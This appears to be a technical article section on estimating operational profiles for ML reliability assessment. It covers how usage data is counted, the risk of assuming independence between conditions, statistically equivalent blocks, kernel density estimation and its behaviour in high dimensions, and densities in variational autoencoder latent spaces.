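Han and colleagues' program finds the peaks and troughs in a car's speed, keeps those where the speed changed by more than a set threshold (5 metres per second), and cuts the trip at those points. It then assigns each piece to one of six types: cruising, braking to a stop and setting off again, slowing and speeding up without a stop, speeding up for a higher limit, slowing for a lower one, and creeping along. A different threshold would produce different frequencies from the same drives. Road type normally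 comes from the car's position. Where the position is missing or too coarse, they suggest inferring road type from other signals such as average speed, but a motorway with a traffic jam can then be misclassified as a city street.

The analyst also has to count demands rather than trips. The average trip in this dataset lasted about 22 minutes, while a typical highway trip covered 87.6 km at 25 to 30 metres per second, which takes about 53 minutes. A camera running at a constant rate would record about two and a half times as many images on the highway trip, so a profile based on trip counts would give highways too little weight.

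The reliability model of Zhao and colleagues requires each cell to have a single correct label, which coarse cells do not have. For example, the cell "clear weather, urban road, daytime" includes pedestrians, buses and empty streets. The tester has to estimate the failure rate of such a cell from individually labelled inputs, in the proportions that occur in use.

### Multiplying separate frequencies

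Even a few dozen combinations of conditions can be hard to count, because some are rare. The frequency of each condition on its own is much easier to obtain. Weather services publish how often it rains, and traffic counters record how busy the roads are, but neither source gives how often rain and busy roads occur together. Multiplying the separate frequencies gives the frequency of the combination only if the conditions are independent.

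*Data Scaling Laws for End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2025) gives figures for a dataset matched to real-world driving:

- Road type: 52% urban, 36% motorway, 8% residential and 4% rural.
- Light: 84% day, 9% night and 7% twilight.
- Road surface: 70% dry, 25% wet, and 5% snow or ice.

These make 36 combinations. If the conditions were independent, the share of driving on rural roads at night on snow or ice would be

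$$0.04 \times 0.09 \times 0.05 = 0.00018$$

or about 2 records in 10,000. But roads freeze more often at night, and winter nights are long. The three percentages on their own are compatible with any share from zero, if this combination never occurs, to 4%, if all the rural driving takes place on icy nights. The top of that range is more than 200 times the product.

Multiplication greatly reduces sampling error. In a log of 1,000 independent records, the expected number from rural roads on icy nights would be 0.18 under independence, so a direct count would most likely find none. Counted separately, the three conditions would have about 40, 90 and 50 records, and the product of their shares would have a sampling error of only about 23%. However, assuming independence introduces a bias of unknown size, which remains however long the log becomes.

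Troffaes and Coolen show how large the effect can be when engineers have tested two components separately and the system fails only if both fail. Suppose each component failed in 10 of 1,000 tests, and s = 2. If the components are independent, the system's failure probability lies between 0.00010 and 0.00014. Without that assumption, and allowing for selective reporting of the tests, the bounds are 0 and 0.011. More separate tests would not close the gap. Troffaes and Coolen warn that wrongly assuming independence may give too precise an answer and underestimate the risk.

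A compromise is to model only the strongest links between variables. In their example, Aghazadeh-Chakherlou and colleagues let weather and speed depend on road type, and traffic depend on the time of day. This requires 8 numbers, compared with 31 for the full set of combinations and 5 for complete independence. However, an expert has to choose the links, and any link left out remains an independence assumption. The example has no link between weather and time of day, so it would miss a connection between darkness and ice.

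### A profile nobody measured

Analysts sometimes state a profile without counting. *More Agents, More Reliable?* (Tunctürk, Papadopoulos and colleagues, 2026) assesses a system in which three language models read a European Chemicals Agency page about a chemical and list its official hazard statements. A majority vote decides which statements to keep. Each demand is one substance, and the substances are divided into two cells, those with a single hazard statement and those with two or more.

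Tunctürk and colleagues recommend the imprecise Dirichlet interval for estimating the weights from a usage log, but they had no log and declared weights of 0.20 and 0.80. They couldn't have sorted a log into their cells anyway, because the cells are defined by the number of hazard statements, which is part of the answer the system is supposed to find. They suggest that a real deployment would need a stand-in visible in the input, such as the size of the molecule. The same problem arises whenever cells are defined by the correct output.

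For the voting system, Tunctürk and colleagues estimate a failure probability of 0.0010 to 0.0336 in the first cell and 0.0443 to 0.0691 in the second. Weighting the first cell by 0.20 and the second by 0.80 gives an overall range of 0.036 to 0.062, with a width of 0.0264. When they let the first cell's weight vary between 0.05 and 0.35, the range grows to about 0.029 to 0.067 and its width to 0.0382. They conclude that uncertainty about the models' failure rates matters more here than uncertainty about use.

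That conclusion depends on the range they chose for the weight. If nothing were known about use, the failure probability could lie between 0.0010 and 0.0691, and uncertainty about use would account for more than half the width of that range. But a range like theirs takes little data to justify. About 27 independent logged demands would be enough to estimate a share of 0.20 to within 0.15 with 95% confidence.

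The intervals also understate the uncertainty in the failure rates, because the test data came from only nine substances, each submitted ten times to each model. When Tunctürk and colleagues counted each substance once instead of every run, the overall range for the voting system widened to 0.048–0.407. Testing more substances would reduce this system's uncertainty far more than refining the profile.

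### Cutting cells to hold a known probability

All the methods above fix the cells first and then estimate their probabilities. An analyst can instead use the data to draw cells whose probabilities follow from how they were drawn.

In one dimension, sorting the data is enough to estimate how often each region occurs. Sorting 999 numbers divides the line into 1,000 gaps, including the two open-ended ones. Another number from the same source is equally likely to take any of the 1,000 places in the ranking, so each gap has an average probability of 1/1,000. The shape of the distribution doesn't matter, because the gaps are narrow where numbers are common and wide where they are rare.

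John Tukey's *Non-Parametric Estimation II. Statistically Equivalent Blocks and Tolerance Regions* (1947) extended the range of ways to do this in many dimensions. It shows how n data points can divide a space into n + 1 blocks of known behaviour. *The Building Blocks of Classical Nonparametric Two-Sample Testing Procedures* (Holcombe, 2025) describes one construction. The first step is to choose a coordinate, such as the brightness of one pixel, and find the data point with the lowest value. Everything below that value is the first block. That point is then set aside, and the process repeats with the remaining points and space, with a coordinate chosen for each cut.

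Holcombe gives the exact distribution of the probability that such blocks hold. For k of the n + 1 blocks together, it is a Beta distribution with parameters k and n + 1 − k, in any number of dimensions. Its mean and standard deviation are

$$\frac{k}{n+1} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \sqrt{\frac{k\,(n+1-k)}{(n+1)^2\,(n+2)}}$$

With n = 999 points and k = 10, the mean is 0.01 and the standard deviation is 0.0031, whatever the profile looks like.

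With 1,000 demands, the estimated probability of a fixed cell whose true probability is 0.01 also has a standard error of 0.0031, so equivalent blocks are no more precise than ordinary counting. Their advantages are that no block starts out empty and the size of the error is known in advance, but the analyst has less control over where the blocks lie and how large they are.

The guarantee requires independent draws from a continuous distribution. Images fit the second condition poorly, because many share exactly the same value at a given pixel. The analyst must also choose the cutting rule before looking at the data, as Holcombe warns. For example, if the draws are uniform, the widest of the 1,000 gaps holds about 0.0075 of the probability on average, so an analyst who picks that gap after seeing the data and assigns it 0.001 underestimates it more than sevenfold.

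In pixel space, these blocks are enormous. Suppose an analyst repeatedly splits the 60,000 MNIST images in half, each time at the median brightness of some pixel. After 16 splits, almost every block is down to a single image. Each block limits at most 16 of the 784 pixels and the rest can take any value, so a single block can contain images of every digit from 0 to 9.

The blocks can follow the data more closely. *Multivariate spacings based on data depth* (2008) ranks points by how central they are in the cloud of data and uses the layers between successive ranks as blocks. But each layer wraps around the whole cloud, so it can group very different inputs that are equally far from the centre.

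### Equal-probability cells in a compressed space

Software testers have tried something similar with a *variational autoencoder*, a neural network that compresses each input into a short code and learns to rebuild the input from it. Training pushes the codes towards a standard normal distribution in the *latent space*, the space of possible codes. If the codes followed that distribution exactly, an analyst could cut each axis at known points of the bell curve and get cells of equal probability without counting any inputs.

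Byun and Rayadurgam (2020), in *Manifold for Machine Learning Assurance*, encoded each MNIST image as eight numbers and cut each axis into three equally probable sections, which makes 3⁸ = 6,561 cells. The 60,000 training images reached only 88.8% of the cells, leaving about 735 empty. If the cells were equally probable, each would be expected to hold about nine images and fewer than one would be expected to stay empty, so the cells are far from equally probable.

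In *Input Distribution Coverage*, Dola, Dwyer and Soffa (2023) use a finer version of the scheme to measure how varied a set of test inputs is. They cut each axis into 20 intervals, each with a probability of 1/20 under the standard normal curve. They acknowledge that the method is accurate only if the codes match that curve. For a network trained on pictures of clothing, they show one axis on which nearly all the codes lie very close to zero, so the two middle intervals hold nearly all of them and most of the others are empty.

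Dola and colleagues discard such axes but keep others on which the codes are clearly bunched. They check which combinations of intervals occur on any three axes at a time, rather than using the full grid, which for one of their CIFAR-10 networks would have 20⁶³, or about 10⁸², cells. This is sensible for measuring variety, but each image belongs to many combinations at once, so their probabilities cannot serve as weights in a sum over separate cells.

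An analyst could remove the dependence on the normal curve by following Tukey and placing the cuts so that they divide the actual codes evenly, but the cells would still be too large for the reliability model. Byun and Rayadurgam also sorted 280,000 handwritten digits from EMNIST, a larger collection, into their 6,561 cells. Images of the digit 0 reached 19.6% of the cells, and images of the digit 1 reached 14.1%. The percentages for all ten digits add up to 214.6%, but together the digits reached only 83.6% of the cells, so an occupied cell contains 2.6 different digits on average.

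At least 14.6% of all the cells must contain two or more different digits, because no cell can contain more than ten. Many of these cells may contain mostly one digit and a few examples of others, since Byun and Rayadurgam found a strong association between cells and digits. The model of Zhao and colleagues still sets the failure rate of every cell with more than one digit to 1. With equal weights on the 6,561 cells, it would assign a failure probability of at least 0.146 to a classifier that never made a mistake.

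## Kernel density estimation of cell probabilities

When an analyst counts data points cell by cell, a point just outside an empty cell has no effect on that cell's estimate. Kernel density estimation keeps the small cells that the reliability model needs, but each point also raises the estimates for the cells around it.

### From data points to cell probabilities

The analyst first places a smooth bump, the *kernel*, on each data point. The usual choice is the bell curve of the normal distribution, known as the Gaussian kernel. The *bandwidth*, h, sets the width of the bumps. The estimated density at a location x is the average height of all the bumps there. In d dimensions, as Chen (2017), in *A Tutorial on Kernel Density Estimation and Recent Advances*, writes it, the estimate is

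$$\hat{f}(x) = \frac{1}{n h^d} \sum_{j=1}^{n} K\!\left(\frac{x - X_j}{h}\right)$$

where X₁ to X_n are the data points and K is a kernel with a total volume of 1. Stretching a bump by a factor h in d directions multiplies its volume by h^d, so dividing by h^d brings the volume back to 1.

Zhao and colleagues calculate a cell's probability by multiplying the density at its centre by its volume. Suppose four data points lie at distances of 0, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.6 from the centre of a cell in their unit square, and h is 0.2. A Gaussian kernel of that width has a height of 3.98 at its centre and 2.41, 0.54 and 0.04 at the other three distances. The average is 1.74, and multiplying by the cell's area of 0.000016 gives a probability of 0.000028. Without the first point, the cell would be empty, but the other three would still give it a density of about 1.00 and a probability of 0.000016.

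Zhao et al. and Dong et al. both print the factor in front of the sum as 1/(nh), which is correct only in one dimension. This factor would make the probabilities in their two-dimensional example add up to at most 0.2, or at most 0.0000128 in eight dimensions with the same bandwidth. Standard software uses the correct power of h, so the error probably affects only the printed formula.

Using the density at the centre is harmless in two dimensions. With h = 0.2 and cells of side 0.004, the density at the peak of a bump differs from the average over the cell by about 0.003%. But if the cell's side is half the bandwidth, the shortcut overstates the probability under a bump centred on the cell by about 1% per dimension, which compounds to a factor of nearly 10¹⁴ over the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image. This error is avoidable with a Gaussian kernel, because a bump's exact probability in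 a box-shaped cell is a product of d one-dimensional normal probabilities.

### Choosing the bandwidth

The bandwidth controls a trade-off between two kinds of error. *Bias* is the error that remains on average over many datasets, and *variance* measures how much the estimate changes from one dataset to the next. For a Gaussian kernel they are approximately

$$\text{bias} \approx \frac{h^2}{2}\,\nabla^2 f(x) \qquad \text{and} \qquad \text{variance} \approx \frac{f(x)}{(4\pi)^{d/2}\, n\, h^d}$$

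where ∇²f is the sum of the second derivatives of the density in each direction. It is negative at a peak and positive in a valley, so smoothing makes peaks too low and valleys too high.

Suppose 1,000 data points are spread evenly over the unit square, where the true density is 1. The standard error of the kernel estimate is about 4.5% with h = 0.2 and more than 220% with h = 0.004, the width of one cell. Counting the points in each cell gives a relative standard error of about 790%, because the average cell contains only 0.016 points.

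A wide bandwidth achieves this precision by blurring the profile. If the demands followed a normal distribution with the same standard deviation, 0.2, in every direction, a bandwidth of 0.2 would halve the average estimate of the density at the centre, from 3.98 to 1.99. More data would not correct this unless the analyst also reduced the bandwidth.

The analyst can choose the bandwidth h by *cross-validation*, which tests the estimate on data that weren't used to build it. Testing on the same data would always favor the narrowest bandwidth, because it puts a tall spike on every data point. In a common version, the analyst sets aside part of the dataset, builds an estimate from the rest, and adds up the logarithms of the estimated density at the points set aside. The analyst repeats this with each part in turn for every candidate bandwidth, then picks the bandwidth with the highest total.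 Dong and colleagues chose h = 0.2 with a cross-validated search over a grid of values.

A quicker method is to work out the best bandwidth for normally distributed data and use it whatever the data look like. Sheather (2004) traces this rule of thumb to work on histograms by Deheuvels in 1977 and Scott in 1979, and credits Bernard Silverman's 1986 textbook with making it popular for kernel estimates. For data with standard deviation 1 in every direction, the rule is

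$$h = \left(\frac{4}{(d+2)\,n}\right)^{1/(d+4)}$$

The shape of the kernel matters much less than its width, according to Chen. The choice of error measure also seems to matter little in a fixed number of dimensions. Scott and Wand (1991), in *Feasibility of Multivariate Density Estimates*, found that the best bandwidths at a single point for absolute and squared error are nearly equal in all dimensions.

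### What the bootstrap misses

The reliability model also needs the variance of each cell probability, which Dong and colleagues estimate with the *bootstrap*. The analyst draws n points at random, with replacement, from the n data points and computes a new density estimate from them. After many repetitions, the variance of the estimates at a cell's centre approximates the sampling variance of the density estimate there. Multiplying this by the square of the cell's volume gives the variance of the cell probability.

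Every bootstrap estimate smooths the density with the same bandwidth, so the bootstrap variance leaves out the smoothing bias. Chen warns that ordinary confidence intervals based on this variance cover the smoothed density instead of the true one, and can miss the true density more often than their stated level implies.

This omission grows with dimension. The squared error is the sum of a squared bias proportional to h⁴ and a variance proportional to 1/(n h^d). At the bandwidth that minimises it, the squared bias is d/4 times the variance. The variance is therefore two-thirds of the squared error in two dimensions, a third in eight and a fifth in sixteen. Chen describes two remedies. The analyst can choose a smaller bandwidth, so that variance dominates and the intervals widen, or estimate the bias from the curvature of the density and subtract it.

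### The example on the unit square

In the running example, the estimated failure probability of 0.004891 is 1.64 times the average cell failure rate of 0.002982. All 62,500 cells have the same area and the square has an area of 1, so this ratio is the average estimated density where the model fails, compared with a density of 1 everywhere if inputs were spread evenly.

The same ratio is 1.03 on the artificial dataset with nearly even demands. On a third dataset, with more data and 250,000 smaller cells, the estimates are 0.005249 and 0.004739, a ratio of 1.11.

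The bandwidth limits how large this ratio can get. No average of bumps can be higher than the peak of a single bump, which is 3.98 for h = 0.2 if h is in the units of the square. The weighted sum therefore could not exceed 3.98 × 0.002982, or 0.0119, even if every data point lay on the model's worst spot. The model's error rate on a separate test set was 0.0180, so with this bandwidth no set of data could have raised the weights enough to explain the difference. Dong and colleagues attribute the low cell failure rates to the model's robustness, meaning it seldom changes its answer within a cell. But empty cells take their labels from the model's own majority vote, which could also make the failure rates too low.

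A bandwidth of 0.2 spans 50 cells. A circle with a radius of two bandwidths contains 86% of a kernel's volume and covers half the area of the square, or about 31,000 cells. Estimates for neighbouring cells are therefore almost perfectly correlated. With evenly spread data, the correlation is above 0.999 for two adjacent cells near the middle. If chance puts a few extra data points near the boundary between the classes, the estimates for thousands of cells rise together, and their errors do not cancel in the sum. The published confidence bound does not account for this because it treats the cell estimates as independent.

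### Probability lost over the edges

Bumps near the border of the square extend beyond it, where there are no cells. For data spread evenly along an axis, the share of probability lost past each end is about h/√(2π), or 0.08 when h = 0.2. That leaves 84% along each axis, so the cell probabilities would add up to 0.84², or about 0.71, instead of 1.

This assumes h is in the units of the square. Some programs multiply the given bandwidth by the standard deviation of the data, which is 0.29 for an even spread. The bumps would then be about 14 cells wide, and the loss would be 9%.

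Rescaling the weights to add up to 1 does not correct their proportions. With h = 0.2 in the units of the square, evenly spread data give an average estimated density of 0.98 at the centre, about 0.5 in the middle of an edge and 0.25 at a corner. After rescaling, the average is 1.38 at the centre and 0.35 at a corner, although the true density is 1 everywhere. If a model makes its mistakes near the centre, as in the running example, rescaling would inflate its estimated failure probability.

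A better correction is to reflect the data points across each edge and add the reflected points' bumps, which puts back inside the square what had spilled out. Chen also mentions correcting with a kernel specially shaped for use near a border. A correction is still needed with a smaller bandwidth h, which only thins the affected strip along the border. Half of any bump centred on an edge lies outside the square, however narrow the bump is, so the estimate at the edge stays at about half the true density.

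Pixel brightness is also bounded, between 0 and 1. If 784 pixel values were independent and uniformly distributed, even a bandwidth of 0.01 would leave only about 0.2% of the estimated probability inside the range of possible images.

### How the need for data grows with dimension

The best bandwidth balances bias, which is proportional to h², against a standard error proportional to 1/√(n h^d). The two are in balance when h shrinks as n^(−1/(d+4)), and the typical error then falls as

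$$n^{-2/(d+4)}$$

*Adaptive greedy algorithm for moderately large dimensions in kernel conditional density estimation* (Nguyen, Lacour and Rivoirard, 2021) gives the general rate as n^(−s/(2s+d)), where s measures how smooth the density is. The rate above is the case s = 2. The general rate is *minimax*, meaning that no method can guarantee a faster one for all densities of that smoothness, so replacing the kernel method with another general-purpose estimator does not remove the limit.

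A tester needs four times as much data to halve the error in a simple proportion. Halving the error of a density estimate takes 8 times as much data in two dimensions, 64 times in eight and 1,024 times in sixteen. In the 784 dimensions of an MNIST image, the factor is about 4 × 10¹¹⁸.

*The curse of dimensionality*, a chapter of online statistics notes, finds that, ignoring constant factors, matching the error bound from 100 data points in one dimension takes about 600 points in three dimensions. By the same rule, it takes 63,000 in eight dimensions and 100 million in sixteen.

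The constants can be included if the true density is known. The classic version of this calculation comes from Silverman (1986), in *Density Estimation for Statistics and Data Analysis*. It takes a standard normal distribution and a Gaussian kernel, and finds the number of data points that brings the expected squared error at the centre, divided by the squared true density, below 0.1. A value of 0.1 corresponds to a typical error of about 32%. The relative squared error is exactly

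$$\left[1-(1+h^2)^{-d/2}\right]^2 + \frac{1}{n}\left[\left(h^2(2+h^2)\right)^{-d/2} - (1+h^2)^{-d}\right]$$

The first term is the squared bias and the second is the variance. Choosing the best h for each dimension gives these requirements:

| Dimensions | Data points needed |
|---|---|
| 1 | 4 |
| 2 | 19 |
| 3 | 67 |
| 5 | 768 |
| 8 | 43,700 |
| 10 | 842,000 |
| 16 | 15 billion |

The 60,000 MNIST training images would be just enough to estimate the density at the centre of an eight-dimensional normal distribution, which is one reason Dong and colleagues fit the kernels to short codes instead of pixels. But the density is easiest to estimate at the centre. At a typical point it is about 55 times lower, and far fewer data points lie nearby.

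Kernel estimates can do poorly even in low dimensions. *Sensitivity-Aware Density Estimation in Multiple Dimensions* (2025) compares a new method with kernel estimates and histograms in simulations. The new method had the lowest squared error at every sample size in two and three dimensions. Its largest advantage was a factor of about 30, with a million points in three dimensions. The kernel estimates used a rule-of-thumb bandwidth, which may explain some of that gap.

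### Structure that reduces the requirement

Some densities are easier to learn because they vary in only a few directions. Nguyen and colleagues give each coordinate its own bandwidth and narrow it only while doing so noticeably changes the estimate. If the density near a point depends on just r of the d coordinates, the error falls almost as fast as it would in r dimensions. With r = 3 and d = 16, halving the error takes about 11 times as much data instead of 1,024 times. The method seldom helps this much with pixels, since the density of real images changes with nearly all of them.

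Data on a thin sheet need a different correction. Kendrick (2025), in *Density Estimation on Rectifiable Sets*, shows that a modified kernel estimator converges to the true density on such lower-dimensional sets. This density is probability per unit of the sheet's own area, so converting it to a cell probability requires multiplying by the area of the sheet inside the cell, which is unknown for images.

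*Factor-Assisted Density Estimation* (2026) gives an error bound that distinguishes the d dimensions of the density from the D dimensions of the surrounding space. Its first terms are the usual squared bias and variance, h^(2β) + 1/(n h^d), where β measures smoothness. Most of the remaining terms shrink as D grows, so a high-dimensional surrounding space can help. But the variance term still contains h^d, so the number of data points needed rises steeply with d.

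Faster computation does not reduce these requirements. A direct calculation evaluates every bump at every cell. In *Data Structures in Kernel Density Estimation*, Devroye and Machell (1985) looked for ways to reduce the computing time when 2,000 points in one dimension strained their computers. Dong and colleagues point to a newer algorithm whose time per query grows more slowly than the number of data points. It returns nearly the same estimate sooner, with the same bias and variance.

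### When a few points decide the estimate

The usual theory fixes the number of dimensions, d, and lets the number of data points, n, grow. In *Kernel Density Estimators in Large Dimensions*, Biroli and Mézard (2024) let both grow while holding α = (ln n)/d constant. They find two critical bandwidths.

Above the higher threshold, the *central limit theorem* applies, so the estimate, which is a sum of many small contributions, is approximately normally distributed and its variance describes its error well. Between the two thresholds, the estimate still settles near its average, but its fluctuations are no longer normal and large errors are much more common. Below the lower threshold, a few of the nearest data points supply almost the whole estimate, no matter how many others there are.

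Biroli and Mézard's example has 164 points from a standard normal distribution in 51 dimensions, so α is 0.1. The thresholds are about 1.61 and 1.37. They computed the estimate at one fixed location for 100,000 simulated datasets. With h = 3, the logarithm of the estimate clustered around the logarithm of its average. With h = 0.9, which is close to the best bandwidth for squared error, it clustered well below that value, because a few datasets with a point unusually near the location raised the average. Their theory also predicts that with h = 0.9, the estimate is on average about as concentrated as if two of the 164 points had contributed all of it equally.

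The formulas for normal data give the thresholds for other cases. The second and third rows below match the numbers of images and code dimensions for MNIST and CIFAR-10, and the last row matches MNIST's number of pixels. Bandwidths are in standard deviations of the data.

| Data points | Dimensions | Rule-of-thumb bandwidth | Central limit theorem fails below | A few points dominate below |
|---|---|---|---|---|
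| 164 | 51 | 0.87 | 1.61 | 1.37 |
| 60,000 | 8 | 0.37 | 0.30 | 0.25 |
| 50,000 | 16 | 0.54 | 0.62 | 0.53 |
| 60,000 | 784 | 0.98 | 3.0 | 2.5 |

The rule-of-thumb bandwidth is above both thresholds in eight dimensions, between them in sixteen, and far below both in 784. An analyst could avoid this in pixel space by using a bandwidth of 3, but each kernel would then be three times as wide as the data, and the estimate would show little of the profile's shape.

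Cross-validation still selects a bandwidth in this regime. Scoring bandwidths by the log density at held-out points amounts to minimising the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far an estimated distribution is from the true one. For normal data, Biroli and Mézard prove that the bandwidth with the smallest divergence lies below the lower threshold.

This matters for the reliability model because Dong and colleagues use the central limit theorem to treat each estimated density as normally distributed. Below the higher threshold, that assumption fails, and a mean and variance no longer describe the likely error. Bootstrapping does not fix the problem, because a resampled dataset omits any given data point about 37% of the time. When an estimate depends on only two or three points, its bootstrap variance mainly reflects whether those points were drawn.

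Evaluating the density at the data points themselves causes a related problem, because each estimate includes the point's own bump. For 50,000 normal data points in sixteen dimensions and the rule-of-thumb bandwidth, that bump is more than 1,000 times as high as the expected contribution of all the others combined at a typical point. Every point's own bump is identical, so nearly all points get almost the same weight, whatever the true density. Leaving out the point's own bump removes this effect, but the estimate then depends on the point's nearest neighbours.

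The thresholds are exact only in the limit of infinitely many dimensions. In eight or sixteen dimensions the changes are gradual, so the figures in the table are rough guides. The theory can still be accurate for finite datasets. In a test with 10,000 points in 1,000 dimensions, Biroli and Mézard measured a divergence close to the one they predicted. A bigger uncertainty is that images are not normally distributed. If they lie near a lower-dimensional surface, its dimension may matter more than the number of pixels.

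### Why rare inputs fare worst

A single threshold for the whole dataset hides differences between common and rare inputs. Merger and Goldt (2026), in *Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models*, derive a separate condition for each location. They use a simple kernel that is constant within a fixed distance and zero beyond it. If the true probability of a data point falling within that distance is q, the chance that none of n points does, and that the estimate is therefore exactly zero, is

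$$(1-q)^n$$

With 60,000 data points, this chance is 0.25% where q is one in 10,000, but 94% where q is one in a million. The same dataset and bandwidth can therefore give a usable estimate for clear daytime roads but no usable one for roads in thick fog. A Gaussian kernel never gives exactly zero, but where no data point lies nearby, its estimate depends mostly on the distance to the nearest one.

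Merger and Goldt tested the idea on diffusion models, the image generators that learn by removing noise. A diffusion model that fits its training images perfectly has learned a kernel density estimate, with a bandwidth set by the amount of noise. The theory predicts that such a model will copy the nearest training image in an isolated region instead of producing a new one. Merger and Goldt trained models on subsets of CIFAR-10 and measured how far each training image was from its ten nearest neighbours. The models copied isolated images more often than images in dense regions, and larger training sets reduced copying in the dense regions first. A diffusion model used in place of the kernel estimate should therefore also give its least reliable densities for rare inputs.

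## Estimating density in an autoencoder's latent space

With 60,000 data points, a kernel estimate can give a rough density at the centre of an eight-dimensional normal distribution. In 784 dimensions, no realistic dataset is large enough. Zhao and colleagues therefore use a variational autoencoder to compress each image into a short code, and estimate the density of the codes. This makes the estimate feasible, but it gives a density over codes rather than over the images on which the classifier's failures occur.

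### How a variational autoencoder learns its codes

A variational autoencoder consists of two neural networks trained together. The *encoder* takes an image and returns a mean, μ_j, and a standard deviation, σ_j, for each of the d numbers in the code. Training draws a code from the normal distribution with those means and standard deviations, and the *decoder* learns to rebuild the image from it. Ghosh, Sajjadi and colleagues point out in *From Variational to Deterministic Autoencoders* (2019) that this amounts to an ordinary autoencoder with noise added to the decoder's input. The noise forces the decoder to return similar images for neighbouring codes.

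Training minimises the sum of two terms. The *reconstruction term* is usually the squared difference between the original image and the rebuilt one. The second term pulls each image's code towards a *standard normal distribution*, which has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in every direction. It is a Kullback–Leibler divergence, and for normal codes it equals

$$\frac{1}{2}\sum_{j=1}^{d}\left(\mu_j^2+\sigma_j^2-1-\ln\sigma_j^2\right)$$

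A code number with mean 1 and standard deviation 0.5 adds 0.82 to this term. One with mean 0 and standard deviation 1 adds nothing, but it is pure noise that gives the decoder no information about the image. Keeping the penalty small therefore conflicts with good reconstruction, and many implementations multiply the second term by an adjustable factor to set the balance.

The squared error also makes decoded images look blurred. Because of the noise, similar images share codes, so a code does not determine which image it came from. *The structure of variational autoencoder latent spaces and its consequences for representation and optimization* (Kalinin, 2026) uses the fact that the decoder with the smallest squared error returns the average of the possible originals, weighted by how likely each one is. If two originals are equally likely and a pixel is black in one and white in the other,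 the decoder makes it mid-grey.

### From codes to weighted norm balls

Dong and colleagues use the trained network as follows:

1. Encode every image in the dataset.
2. Fit a kernel density to the codes.
3. Read off the estimated density at a code, which becomes its weight.
4. Decode that code into what they call a "clean" image, one that keeps the main features and loses the fine detail.
5. Place a norm ball around the decoded image and estimate the classifier's failure rate on random images from inside the ball.

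In the 2021 version of the model, Zhao and colleagues divided the latent space into cells small enough that codes of different classes should not share one. The smallest separation they found between classes was 0.1003 for the MNIST digits and 0.1947 for the CIFAR-10 photographs, so they used cell sides of 0.1 and 0.125. A latent cell's failure rate was the average failure rate of the norm balls around many images decoded from that cell. The 2022 version drops the latent cells and gives each code in the dataset one norm ball.

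| Images | Values per image | Numbers in the code | Values per code number | Norm-ball size (2022) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 784 | 8 | 98 | 0.3 |
| CIFAR-10 | 3,072 | 16 | 192 | 0.1 |
| Underwater robot | 196,608 | 8 | 24,576 | 0.06 |

The underwater images are 256-by-256-pixel colour pictures from a simulated robot that inspects six kinds of object, such as pipes and oil barrels, in a tank. A simulated tank contains far less variety than the sea, which may be why eight numbers per image were enough for Dong and colleagues. For CIFAR-10, sixteen numbers may be too few, since even the low estimates of its intrinsic dimension run from 13 to 26. Kalinin notes that when a code is too short, the network has to discard some of the variation between images or mix it into coordinates that already encode something else.

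### Three densities in one latent space

Three densities are easy to confuse here. Training favours the standard normal. The encoder produces the actual distribution of codes when it processes real demands. The kernel fit estimates that distribution from a finite dataset.

Kalinin's simplest model shows how far apart they can be. It has two equally common classes of image and a single code number. Suppose the codes of one class are centred on −0.95 and those of the other on 0.95, each with a standard deviation of 0.32. Together, the codes have mean 0 and variance 1, like a standard normal. Kalinin shows that an ideally trained network will generally match the standard normal's mean and variance, so checking them is a weak test of whether the rest of the distribution matches. The table gives the three densities at three codes, with a kernel of bandwidth 0.2 on each image's mean code.

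| Code | Standard normal | Actual codes, including encoder noise | Kernel fit to the mean codes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.014 | 0.00003 |
| 0.95 | 0.25 | 0.63 | 1.0 |
| 2 | 0.054 | 0.0025 | 0.000001 |

The standard normal is highest at 0, where its density is 28 times the actual density. The decoder outputs an even blend of the two classes there. *CoVAE* (2025) calls such places "prior holes", regions where the standard normal has probability but the decoder does not produce images like those in the data.

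The last two columns differ because the kernel fit leaves out the encoder's noise. Kalinin warns that this can matter a great deal when the pull is strong, because the mean codes can then bunch together while the noise around each stays wide. For cell probabilities, the mean codes are the more sensible choice because they assign each image to exactly one latent cell. A noisy code could land in a different cell each time the encoder runs.

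Training leaves holes because it pulls each image's codes toward the standard normal separately. *Distribution Matching Variational AutoEncoder* (2025) argues that this puts no explicit constraint on the overall distribution of codes, so with a powerful decoder, the encoder can learn to separate the codes into isolated clusters. The pull term does constrain the overall distribution indirectly, because its average over all images equals the divergence between that distribution and the standard normal plus the information that a noisy code carries about its image. Making this average small brings the overall distribution close to the standard normal, but it also leaves the codes with little information about the images.

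The underwater network may be an example. Dong and colleagues report an average divergence of 1.73 on its test images. If that is the total over the eight code numbers, a noisy code carries at most 1.73 natural units of information, enough to tell apart five or six equally likely images. If it is the average per code number, the limit is about a million images. The mean codes can distinguish more images than this, but the decoder learned from the noisy ones.

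Strengthening the pull closes the holes. *Learning Energy-based Variational Latent Prior for VAEs* (2025) found that the mismatch was negligible at a very high strength. However, this makes reconstructions poor, which few practitioners want.

Using the standard normal as the operational profile would be riskiest for rare inputs. In Kalinin's two-class model, a class with 5% of the data can receive only 0.2% of the standard normal's probability. Suppose that class consists of night images, and a road-sign model fails with probability 0.05 on night images and 0.001 on all others. The true failure probability is 0.00345, but giving night images a weight of 0.2% produces an estimate of 0.0011, about a third of the true value. The standard normal can also give a class too much weight. In one of Kalinin's calculations, a class that looks like a blend of two common ones had 3% of the data but received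 5.6% of the probability.

### Fitting a density after training

The usual remedy is to leave the codes as they are and learn their distribution afterwards. Ghosh and colleagues tested a version of this that needs little computation. They generated images by decoding random codes, drawn first from a single normal distribution and then from a mixture of ten normal distributions fitted to the codes. They scored the results with the Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares a set of generated images with a set of real ones and is lower when the two sets are more alike.

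| Model | MNIST | CIFAR-10 | CelebA (faces) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Variational autoencoder | 19.2 → 17.7 | 106.4 → 103.8 | 48.1 → 45.5 |
| Wasserstein autoencoder | 20.4 → 9.4 | 117.4 → 93.5 | 53.7 → 42.7 |
| Plain autoencoder | 58.7 → 10.7 | 84.7 → 76.5 | 127.9 → 45.1 |

Training a plain autoencoder doesn't push its codes towards any particular distribution, so for this model the single normal was also fitted to the codes. Training a Wasserstein autoencoder pushes the codes as a group towards the standard normal. Both models improved greatly on some datasets. The ordinary variational autoencoder, the type used in the reliability model, improved by only 2% to 8%. There was little room for improvement on MNIST, because the decoder's reconstructions of real test images scored 18.3, slightly worse than the new images.

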